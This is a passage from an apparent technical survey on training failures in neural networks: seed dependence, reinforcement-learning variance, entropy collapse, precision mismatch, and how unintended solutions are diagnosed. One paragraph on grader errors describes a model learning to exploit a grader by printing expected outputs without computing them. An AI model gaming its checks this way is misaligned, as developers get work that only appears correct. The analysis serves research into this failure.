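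### Effects of earlier training

Most models are trained in several stages, each starting from what the previous one produced, and an early stage can do lasting damage. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks never caught up with those trained on sharp pictures from the start. Turning the pictures upside down for the first phase did almost no lasting harm. The researchers called the sensitive early phase a critical period, by analogy with the development of vision in animals. The sharp pictures specified the task equally well for both groups of networks, so the permanent shortfall is a learning failure.

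Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each of which involved telling apart two kinds of object in photographs. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. Over the sequence, many hidden units stopped responding to any input. Regularly resetting a few little-used units preserved the ability to learn. Pascanu and colleagues cite work that traces part of the problem to ill-conditioning, and they expect stronger optimisers to reduce it.

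The tasks in that experiment kept changing, which is unusual in pretraining, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) reports a related problem in language models. Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests, so a lower pretraining loss does not guarantee a better final model. They argue that long pretraining makes a model's abilities more sensitive to any change in its parameters, so fine-tuning damages more of what it knows.

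Whether an early training stage helps may depend on the seed. Some developers briefly train a language model on an artificial language of nested brackets before giving it real text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports three runs of each set-up on models with 154 million parameters, covering several natural languages. For some set-ups, the bracket stage made later learning more efficient in one run and less efficient in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that with 3 billion parameters, the overall effect was stable in direction and size across three seeds, although recall of exact text improved in only two of them.

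Earlier training also roughly determines where in parameter space a model ends up. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of models pretrained from different seeds, the averaged model performed close to random guessing. When they averaged models that had continued training from the same pretrained parameters, the averaged model did slightly better than an ensemble. Separate pretraining runs seem to end in different basins, with high loss along the straight line between them, while later training from a shared start tends to stay in one basin. This is probably why the *Olmo 3* team could average two runs of a later stage.

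### Do larger models converge?

Some researchers expect the differences between runs to shrink as models improve. One reason is that a model that fitted the data distribution perfectly would give every token its true probability, so any two such models would make the same predictions. Huh and colleagues (2024) go further with their Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models trained on different data, even different kinds such as text and images, are converging on a shared internal representation of the world. Among the 78 vision models they compared, the more capable ones represented images more similarly. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, although the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

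Studies of small networks also find common structure despite differences in detail. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 3 million parameters from four random seeds. They measured how each attention head (a unit that collects information from earlier tokens) affected the prediction of different kinds of token. Different heads did the same job in different runs, but the four models were organised very similarly overall.

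Some evidence suggests that larger models vary less between seeds. Larger Pythia models agreed more with one another by the end of training, and the larger Qwen model learned the exam format from every seed. But the only outliers in *PolyPythias* were among its largest models. Few groups have trained big models from many seeds. The largest set that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten models with 7 billion parameters each, far smaller than current commercial systems.

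The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly rest on different measurements. Convergence appears in averages over many inputs, while the differences between models are greatest for rare tokens and for abilities near the limit of what a model can learn. Models with similar representations can also behave differently. For example, two refund models could both represent the fraud flag, but only one of them might use it to refuse a request. Scale probably makes common behaviour more uniform, and any given rare case should also become more reliable as models see more examples of it. But larger models are also expected to handle rarer cases, where the outcome may still depend on the seed.

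Even complete agreement between runs would not show that they had reached the intended optimum. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine Pythia runs with 160 million parameters. Three varied the whole seed, three only the data order and three only the initial parameters. The models had to choose between two answers in sentences that repeat a name. At one stage of training, all nine preferred the wrong answer, with accuracies between 14.7 and 36.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. This preference weakened or reversed in every run when the researchers replaced the second occurrence of the name with a different one.

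## Reinforcement learning: when the model produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, whereas most of the training runs described so far used examples collected in advance. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, often for mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. The model attempts a task and a grader gives the attempt a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An update then makes rewarded attempts more probable, which changes the policy and therefore the attempts used for the next update. Even if the tasks and the reward are right and never change, a policy that doesn't produce a good solution can't learn from one.

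### The policy gradient and its variance

The aim is to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible responses y of π(y)·R(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y and R(y) is its reward. Only π depends on the parameters. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇ln π(y), the gradient is

∇(average reward) = average of R(y)·∇ln π(y) over the model's own attempts

A developer can estimate this average by sampling attempts, without knowing how the grader works. This estimate, called the policy gradient, is correct on average but very noisy.

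Suppose a model solves a task with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is one adjustable score. The gradient for s is 1 − p in supervised training, where the developer supplies the correct answer, but the policy gradient used in reinforcement learning averages p(1 − p). With p = 0.001, these are 0.999 and 0.000999, so the policy gradient is on average 1,000 times smaller. A single attempt gives a gradient of 0.999 once in 1,000 tries and 0 the rest of the time, so its typical error is 32 times its average. Reducing the error to a tenth of the average would require averaging over about 100,000 attempts.

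Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes some of the noise. If a correct answer earns 11 and a wrong one 10, with p = 0.5, single attempts give gradients of 5.5 and −5, but their average is 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, every attempt gives exactly 0.25. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average because ∇ln π(y) averages to zero over the model's attempts. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

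A response may contain thousands of tokens and earn one reward at the end, so training makes a pointless detour in a correct solution more probable along with the steps that mattered. Only many further attempts can separate the two. The gridworld experiments in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* used a standard improvement that credits each move only with rewards that come after it, but this doesn't help when all the reward comes at the end.

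### Groups without a learning signal

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, takes its baseline from several attempts at the same task. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1/7. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the group adds nothing to the update.

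| Success chance per attempt | Groups of 8 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% |

If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, an update on 64 tasks with eight attempts each has a 60 per cent chance of containing no success. Groups of 64 attempts would contain a success 6.2 per cent of the time, but each group takes eight times as much computation, so the developer gets slightly fewer useful groups for the same total computation.

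The signal also disappears at the bottom of the table, where there is little left to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model trains on one problem until it solves that problem nearly every time. The GRPO advantage should then be zero, yet performance on other problems keeps improving. The paper links this to an extra term in the objective that rewards varied output.

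### How an early strategy crowds out a better one

A rare strategy also has to compete with more common ones. Suppose a model uses method A on 20 per cent of its attempts and succeeds with it 60 per cent of the time. Method B succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but the model uses it on only 1 attempt in 1,000. All its other attempts fail. The average push on a method's score is the method's probability multiplied by its success rate minus the overall success rate:

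- Method A: 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.121) = 0.096
- Method B: 0.001 × (0.95 − 0.121) = 0.0008

The push on A is more than 100 times stronger than the push on B. If each method has its own score and the updates are exact, B's share has fallen to about 1 attempt in 4,000 by the time A makes up 99 per cent. At that point, only about one in 500 groups of eight attempts contains B. B's advantage is also smaller, because it is measured against an overall success rate that has risen to about 0.6. Exact gradients would still bring B back eventually, but with sampled attempts and a limited budget, the run may well finish with A.

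The refund model shows how long the last part of training can take. Suppose the model either approves or refuses each request, earns a reward of 1 for the right decision, and sees 1 flagged request in every 100. With exact gradients and the same settings as before, supervised training took about 6,200 updates to learn the rule. After a million policy gradient updates, the general approval parameter a is about 11.5 and the flag parameter b is only about −0.12, so the model still approves flagged requests with probability 0.99999. It would need more than 10³⁵ updates to learn the rule.

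A confident mistake produces a large gradient in supervised training but almost none in reinforcement learning, because a model that is confident that it should approve a request rarely samples a refusal. If 1 request in 10,000 is flagged and the model refuses flagged requests with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it makes about one rewarded refusal per 100 million requests. Its average reward is already about 0.9998. An optimiser such as Adam can enlarge a small gradient, but there is nothing to enlarge when none of the sampled attempts is a refusal.

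The reward specifies the rule completely, so this is a learning failure. The gridworld mouse was in a similar position before it learned to go straight to the cheese.

### Entropy collapse

A strategy can also crowd out another that is equally good. Suppose a task has two correct solutions, and the model produces one with probability 0.4, the other with probability 0.04, and otherwise fails. Both solutions earn a reward of 1, but training reinforces the common one ten times as strongly because the model samples it ten times as often. After one update with a learning rate of 1, the common solution goes from 10 times as probable as the rare one to about 12 times.

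Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ π(token)·ln π(token)

Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. In many runs, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution falls quickly early in training and stays low, which researchers call entropy collapse.

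Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the plain run, entropy collapsed, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose sharply and then levelled off. In another run, they added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level, and adjusted the size of the bonus during training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered to about its original level, and accuracy ended higher than in the plain run. A developer can therefore improve accuracy without entropy collapse. Collapse also made the model overconfident, as the probabilities it gave to wrong and right responses both rose and moved closer together.

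Part of the collapse came from a safety limit in GRPO. The method compares each token's new probability with its old one and, at the default setting, stops pushing once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push above 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, entropy increased instead of collapsing. Lowering the bottom limit to 0.72 made the collapse worse because it let improbable tokens fall further. Entropy also fell when the training problems were less varied or when each batch of attempts was reused for more updates at the default limits. Reusing batches raised the reward on the training problems but improved average accuracy on similar test problems by less than one percentage point.

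They trace most of the decline to tokens with positive advantages. *UloRL* (2025) narrows this down to tokens that the model already predicts with very high probability in correct answers. Entropy rose in all three models tested when the updates excluded those tokens.

Simpler remedies have had mixed results. According to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed entropy bonus is not enough. Jin and colleagues, however, found that a fixed bonus reduced overconfidence, though its size is hard to choose because a small bonus does nothing and a large one raises entropy sharply.

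High entropy matters during training because a model that always writes much the same thing is unlikely to find a better solution, but it is not a goal in itself. On most of Jin and colleagues' tests, entropy was only weakly related to accuracy, and on a programming test, higher entropy went with clearly lower accuracy.

### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already samples, the base model it starts from may limit what it can achieve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

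*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how base models and their versions trained with reinforcement learning performed on mathematics, programming and visual problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

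Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time if the model becomes reliable on some problems and stops solving others. Suppose the base model solves each problem on 2 per cent of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2 per cent and its pass@256 is 99 per cent. If training raises the success rate to 90 per cent on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

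Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them it gave at least one sound line of reasoning. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, so low entropy accounts for only part of the loss.

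Other studies also found that the base model was already capable of much of the improvement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training in this study came from putting answers in the required format, although 2,000 further steps modestly improved the answers themselves.

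Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the gain from reinforcement learning to particular tokens. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They had the base model generate the responses, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4 per cent of positions. This hybrid reached 18.4 per cent. Starting the base model's responses with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to raise its score to 13.2 per cent. Given 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, so most of the accuracy gain did not depend on the narrowing that came with it. The hybrid runs both models at every token, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a practical method.

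The best evidence on the other side comes from problems that the base model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting coloured tapes, so that no solutions could have appeared in pretraining. On one family of 100 test puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none in 128 attempts each. Plain GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test case, made no progress. The team then tried first rewarding the share of test cases passed, and switched to the all-or-nothing reward once the model occasionally produced a complete solution. Fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct for about 450 steps, after which the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

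The result refutes the view that a model can never learn to solve problems that its base model fails in 128 attempts. But training had to start with a different reward, because the original reward alone had failed. As with sparse parities, the flat curve was also misleading. A developer who gave up at step 400 would have concluded that the model could not learn to solve the puzzles.

Results on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine known skills appear to conflict. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions separately learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also report that reinforcement learning produced new combinations in the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, and that pass@k does not fully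 reveal them. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models move from two-part problems to longer chains only if supervised training had already included some two-part examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved strongly on separate mathematical skills, but the gains mostly did not carry over to problems requiring both skills, and the models almost never solved problems that called for a new strategy.

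Qu's own experiment suggests why the results differ. Three small models learned to do each of two operations almost perfectly: rotating a five-digit string by one place and adding 3 to its first digit. They then trained with GRPO on problems that mixed the two operations in sequences of two to four steps, and were rewarded only if everything was right. In a second version, the models saw 100 worked examples of such sequences before the GRPO training.

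| Model | Success before and after GRPO, separate operations only | Success before and after GRPO, with 100 worked mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% |

Gemma seems to be an exception in the first version, because it had solved none of the test problems beforehand. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. These few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for GRPO to learn from. There is no evidence that the other two models had even that many.

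*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows a similar pattern in chains of four text operations. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent. Supervised training on combinations of operations reached about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 50 per cent, with half the token budget of the failed run.

These results suggest that the main obstacle is exploration, more than what a network can represent. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) draws the same conclusion from problems that base models failed in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved few of them, while models trained on a stronger model's worked solutions did better. What counts as "beyond the base model" therefore depends on how many attempts a developer can run and whether anything earns reward along the way.

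### When generation and training disagree

The policy gradient assumes the attempts come from the policy being updated. In practice, developers generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, because each is fast at its task. Both programs use the same parameters, but they round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Small differences multiply over a long response. If the training program gave every token in a 5,000-token response a probability 0.1 per cent higher than the generating program did, its probability for the whole response would be about 148 times as high. Developers can correct for the mismatch by weighting each attempt by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for it. But these weights vary so much that they bring back the variance problem, and capping them makes the gradient wrong on average. Even a perfect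 correction optimises the model for the training program, while users get text from the generating program.

Qi and colleagues tested how much damage the mismatch does. They took 1,460 problems from a standard mathematics collection, choosing ones that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved on 20 to 80 per cent of attempts. Since the model could sometimes solve every problem and the grader was correct, a sound method should reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy. Plain GRPO peaked at 73 per cent in one software framework and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. The best existing correction reached 95 per cent, but slowly.

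The cause was a number format. Most developers train with BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range but keeps few digits. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 also uses 16 bits but covers a smaller range more finely, and its next number above 1 is about 1.001. When Qi and colleagues used FP16 for both generation and training, the mismatch in the probabilities of whole responses became about 24 times smaller, and accuracy on the selected problems reached 99 per cent. A basic policy gradient in FP16 beat every corrected method in BF16.

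To check that precision was responsible, they varied it separately for training and generation. With training kept in BF16, more precise generation delayed the collapse, and 32-bit generation prevented it but was nearly three times slower. They also fixed a bug in one framework's version of GRPO before comparing methods, and saw the same pattern in the other framework. FP16's advantage also held for other model families and for models of 14 and 30 billion parameters.

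This is a clear learning failure, because the problems, grader and model were all adequate and rounding error in the training loop made the run collapse. The mismatch grew before each collapse, so developers could monitor it as a warning. FP16 has its own drawback, because very small gradients round to zero unless the software scales them up first. Qi and colleagues also expect that its limited range could cause trouble in extremely large models.

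### Noisy graders and faulty environments

A grader that makes mistakes at random mostly slows learning, as random label errors do. If it rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, regardless of their content, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. The best policy is the same as with a perfect grader, and the average gradient is 80 per cent as large.

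The same error rate does much more harm when successes are rare. Suppose the model solves a task on 1 attempt in 1,000, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. About 8.5 per cent of groups of eight attempts then contain a reward, compared with 0.8 per cent if the grader made no errors, but 10 out of every 11 rewarded answers are wrong. Over enough attempts, the effects of these mistaken rewards cancel out, because the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In a short run, however, the model may start to repeat a wrong answer that was rewarded by chance.

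Grading errors that depend on what the model does don't average out, and the model can learn to exploit them. Suppose the grader accepts any program that prints the expected output without computing it. If the model writes such a program on 1 attempt in 100 and a real solution on 1 in 1,000, training initially reinforces the trick ten times as much. If both always earned full reward, the objective would be underspecified. But real attempts at a solution sometimes fail and the trick never does, so the reward favours the trick, which makes this a specification failure. Better exploration would only help the model find the trick sooner.

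An incorrect answer key falls between the two. The wrong entries may look random across tasks, but all attempts at the same task are graded against the same entry. If the model never produces the wrong answer in the key, all its attempts earn 0 and the task gives GRPO no training signal. If it occasionally does, training reinforces that answer every time.

The environment in which a model acts can fail in the same two ways. If a test server crashes on a random tenth of attempts and the software records a reward of 0, the training signal is weaker but still favours the right policy. If the server instead cuts off slow programs, a careful method that is right 90 per cent of the time but runs out of time on half its attempts earns 0.45 on average. A quick method that is right 60 per cent of the time and always finishes earns 0.6, so training will favour it, although the developer never meant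 to reward speed. A developer can look for this fault by checking whether runs fail more often for some kinds of attempt than for others, and then rerunning the timed-out programs with a longer limit.

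## What unintended solutions look like, and how to trace their cause

Even on the kind of data it was trained on, a model can differ from the intended solution in two ways. It may make errors, usually on rare cases, or it may always give the right output, but by a method the developer did not intend.

The loss measures only a network's errors. Errors that remain after training point to a learning failure if the data specify the right answers and the network could have produced them. An unintended method that makes no errors is a case of underspecification. Anyone who finds an unintended method inside a network therefore has to show that it raises the loss before calling it a failure of training.

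### Arithmetic from partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J as these language models completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". None of the models had extra training on arithmetic.

To find which components produced the model's answers, the team ran the model on one prompt and replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later layers produced the answer. When the team fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, the circuit still accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it normally solved.

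In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. Many of them followed a simple rule. One neuron responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such rule.

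A few rules of this kind can together pick out the answer to 226 − 68, even though no single neuron has to compute it exactly. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 has the right remainder.

Nikankin and colleagues checked that the rules mattered by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other problems. The remaining accuracy came partly from other rules, since each problem triggers several.

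With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications, and Pythia got 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong triggered more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. However, those neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

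This is a mixture of the two outcomes. When the answer is right, the loss is the same whichever method produced it, so the data cannot favour column-by-column addition over a set of partial rules. The wrong answers are probably learning failures, because arithmetic has definite answers and much smaller networks can learn exact addition on a limited range. This is uncertain because nobody has measured how much an exact solution would lower these models' loss on their own training text, where any particular sum may be very rare.

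More training strengthened the rules without replacing them. In saved versions of Pythia from update 23,000 to update 143,000, the final set of neurons built up gradually. Neurons already in that set explained on average 79 per cent of the rules' contribution in each version. The team found no sign of an earlier, different mechanism.

People chose the categories of rule, so the test could have missed a more unified description. A number such as 226 is also a single token in these models, which makes digit-by-digit methods unnatural for them. All four models date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer immediately, so the results may not carry over to newer models that write out their working.

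### Exact shortcuts and counts that never appear

A finite automaton is a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a limited number of states. The simplest example tracks parity, and its state flips whenever it reads a 1. The obvious method takes 100 steps for 100 symbols, but a transformer with a few layers can't perform that many steps in sequence.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" for any solution that needs far fewer layers than there are steps. Unlike the shortcuts discussed so far, such a solution can be exactly right. For instance, a network can combine neighbouring pairs of symbols, then pairs of pairs, and finish 100 symbols in seven rounds. For parity, it can count the 1s and check whether the total is even. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can track every finite automaton with a number of layers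 that grows only logarithmically with sequence length.

They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using up to a million random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99 per cent of the states correctly on new sequences from the same distribution. Individual runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy as training continued. If one run succeeds and another with the same network and data distribution fails, the second is a learning failure.

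The small remaining error may have a different cause. A network that counts the 1s has to learn which counts are even, and it may fail on a count that was not in its training data. In a random sequence of 100 symbols with equal chances of 0 and 1, the chance of more than 75 ones is about 1 in 11 million, so a sample of a million sequences has only a 9 per cent chance of including at least one. The training distribution does specify the right answer for such sequences, but the sample is unlikely to contain any. Bottou and Bousquet call this estimation error, and a better optimiser would not remove it.

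The transformers' accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the share of 1s in the test sequences, as the counting explanation predicts. It also fell on longer sequences. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory after every symbol, stayed perfect on both tests, as did a transformer trained to write out each state and concentrate on recent symbols.

Another experiment comes closer to separating a failure of search from a lack of information. The team trained transformers and an LSTM on an automaton that tracks the order of five objects, and hid most of the state labels. With so few labels, the transformers could fail to find a good solution while the LSTM still succeeded, so the data were evidently sufficient for at least one learner. But the LSTM's design already suits step-by-step updating, so some of the information may have come from there rather than from the data.

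### Two methods of modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks placed the numbers around circles but used the circles in different ways.

In the method that the paper calls the Clock, the network adds the two angles. In the Pizza method, it takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. If the angles are α and β, the midpoint is

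cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The midpoint's direction therefore gives half the sum of the angles, up to a half turn, which is enough to identify the answer. The farther apart the two numbers are on the circle, the closer the midpoint is to the centre and the harder its direction is to read. With 59 evenly spaced numbers, two that are 29 places apart have a midpoint only 0.027 from the centre of a circle of radius 1. On a second circle that spaces the numbers twice as far apart, the same pair has a midpoint 0.999 from the centre.

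The trained networks also combined several circles. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network was 32.8 per cent accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4 per cent accurate with three. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. A standard transformer tended to learn the Clock method, while one with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the Pizza method. Small changes in settings or initial parameters could change which method a network learned.

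This is a pure case of underspecification. A network can answer all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs correctly with either method, so no further example could show that one is right and the other wrong.

It is also uncertain whether the methods really differ. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out a single, more general procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the overlap of several such sets gives the answer.

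Their theory also gives the number m of circles that a network needs for n numbers. If the spacings are random, every wrong answer scores at least δm below the right one with probability ρ or more, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five circles are enough for 59 numbers and nine for 5,900. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles in trained networks of several designs did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

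The partial rules in language models also narrow down an answer through overlapping sets. If the sets always left only the correct answer, there would be little reason to deny that the model had an algorithm. The models' errors are therefore a stronger reason than their untidy method to deny that they have an algorithm for arithmetic. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise expect networks to learn programs that resemble collections of partial programs and heuristics.

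Researchers can also misread a network's internals. One group proposed that networks use the same algorithm for modular addition and for combining permutations. Later work under identical conditions concluded that the permutation networks use a different one. A network's errors are easy to count, but a claim about its method is an interpretation that needs its own tests.

### Correct outputs with disordered internals

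*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others with SGD to reproduce the same pictures. The two kinds of network had matching outputs but different internal features. In the evolved networks, separate parts of the network tended to control meaningful parts of the picture. The SGD networks split up the same information and mixed it with unrelated information, which the paper calls a fractured entangled representation.

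This is also underspecification, because the picture was correct and the loss depended only on the pixels' colours, not on how the network organised them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SGD, since the evolved networks were shaped by a long history of human choices and had no fixed target.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that predict sequences well have learned the laws behind them, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on planetary orbits, then adapted it to new tasks that depend on the same physics. The model predicted orbits well, but what it learned on the new tasks did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. Predicting positions doesn't require a model to represent forces, so a developer who wanted the model to use Newton's law had left that requirement out of the constraint set. The result would be a learning failure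 only if using the law would also have lowered the loss on the original orbits.

### Tests for finding the cause

Diagnosing each of these cases depends on comparing the network's solution with one it did not reach. On synthetic data, a developer can often make that comparison directly.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the loss with the best possible on synthetic data | Clearly higher | At least one requirement is unmet |
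| | About equal | Underspecification, or errors too rare to detect |
| Build the intended solution by hand and compare | It has a lower training loss | Learning failure |
| | It has a higher training loss but a lower loss on new data | Too small a sample |
| | It has a higher loss on both | Specification failure |
| Start training from the intended solution | The model stays there | Ordinary training could not find it |
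| | The model leaves and the training objective falls | The objective favours something else |
| | The model leaves and the training objective rises | Updates are too large or too noisy |
| Train longer | The errors disappear | The run was too short |
| Vary the seed and optimiser | Some runs succeed | Chance or the choice of optimiser |
| | All runs fail in the same way | The objective, the data, or a target that gradients cannot find |

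A formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules, makes a good test because the best possible loss is known. The language aⁿbⁿ contains the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with as many b's as a's. If the program that generates the strings moves on to the b's with probability 0.3 after each a, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.88 bits on each of these choices. An average string contains 3.33 of them, and everything after the first b is predictable. The lowest possible population loss is therefore 2.94 bits per string, and any loss above that is a measurable shortfall.

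A random test sample will miss rare strings. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) instead tests every string up to a set limit and weights each by its true probability. It also avoids accuracy as a measure, because a model can rank the right symbol first every time and still give it the wrong probability.

Building the intended solution by hand shows that the network can represent it, which rules out approximation error. The developer should then compare the losses of the hand-built and trained solutions with and without any penalty on weight size, since a penalty can give the intended solution a high loss even if it predicts perfectly.

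The most direct test is to start training from the intended solution, but this can mislead if the starting model follows the rule without having reached the optimum. The refund model in the curriculum example was such a model, and it temporarily lost the rule on the natural mix. The test therefore has to start from the complete solution. The developer should also repeat it at a lower learning rate, in case the solution is too sharp to be stable at the original rate.

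Training for longer gives clear evidence only when it works. If performance stays on a plateau, as it can on sparse parities, the search is not necessarily stuck.

Seeds and optimisers are the easiest to vary. The comparison should include a method that does not use gradients, such as a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. If it reaches the same wrong solution, gradients are unlikely to be the cause. A developer should also compare more than the loss. When Pascanu and colleagues trained a network on pairs of digits in turn, its internal features for different digits were more alike with Adam than with Shampoo.

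Nobody can set a large language model's weights by hand to make it behave as intended. But a developer can add a synthetic rule with a known best loss to the training data and check whether the model learns it. The developer can also train a copy with extra help, such as worked intermediate steps, until it behaves as intended. The copy's loss on the original data then shows whether the original objective favours that behaviour, although the copy may differ from the first model in other ways.

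### A correct network that is not the optimum

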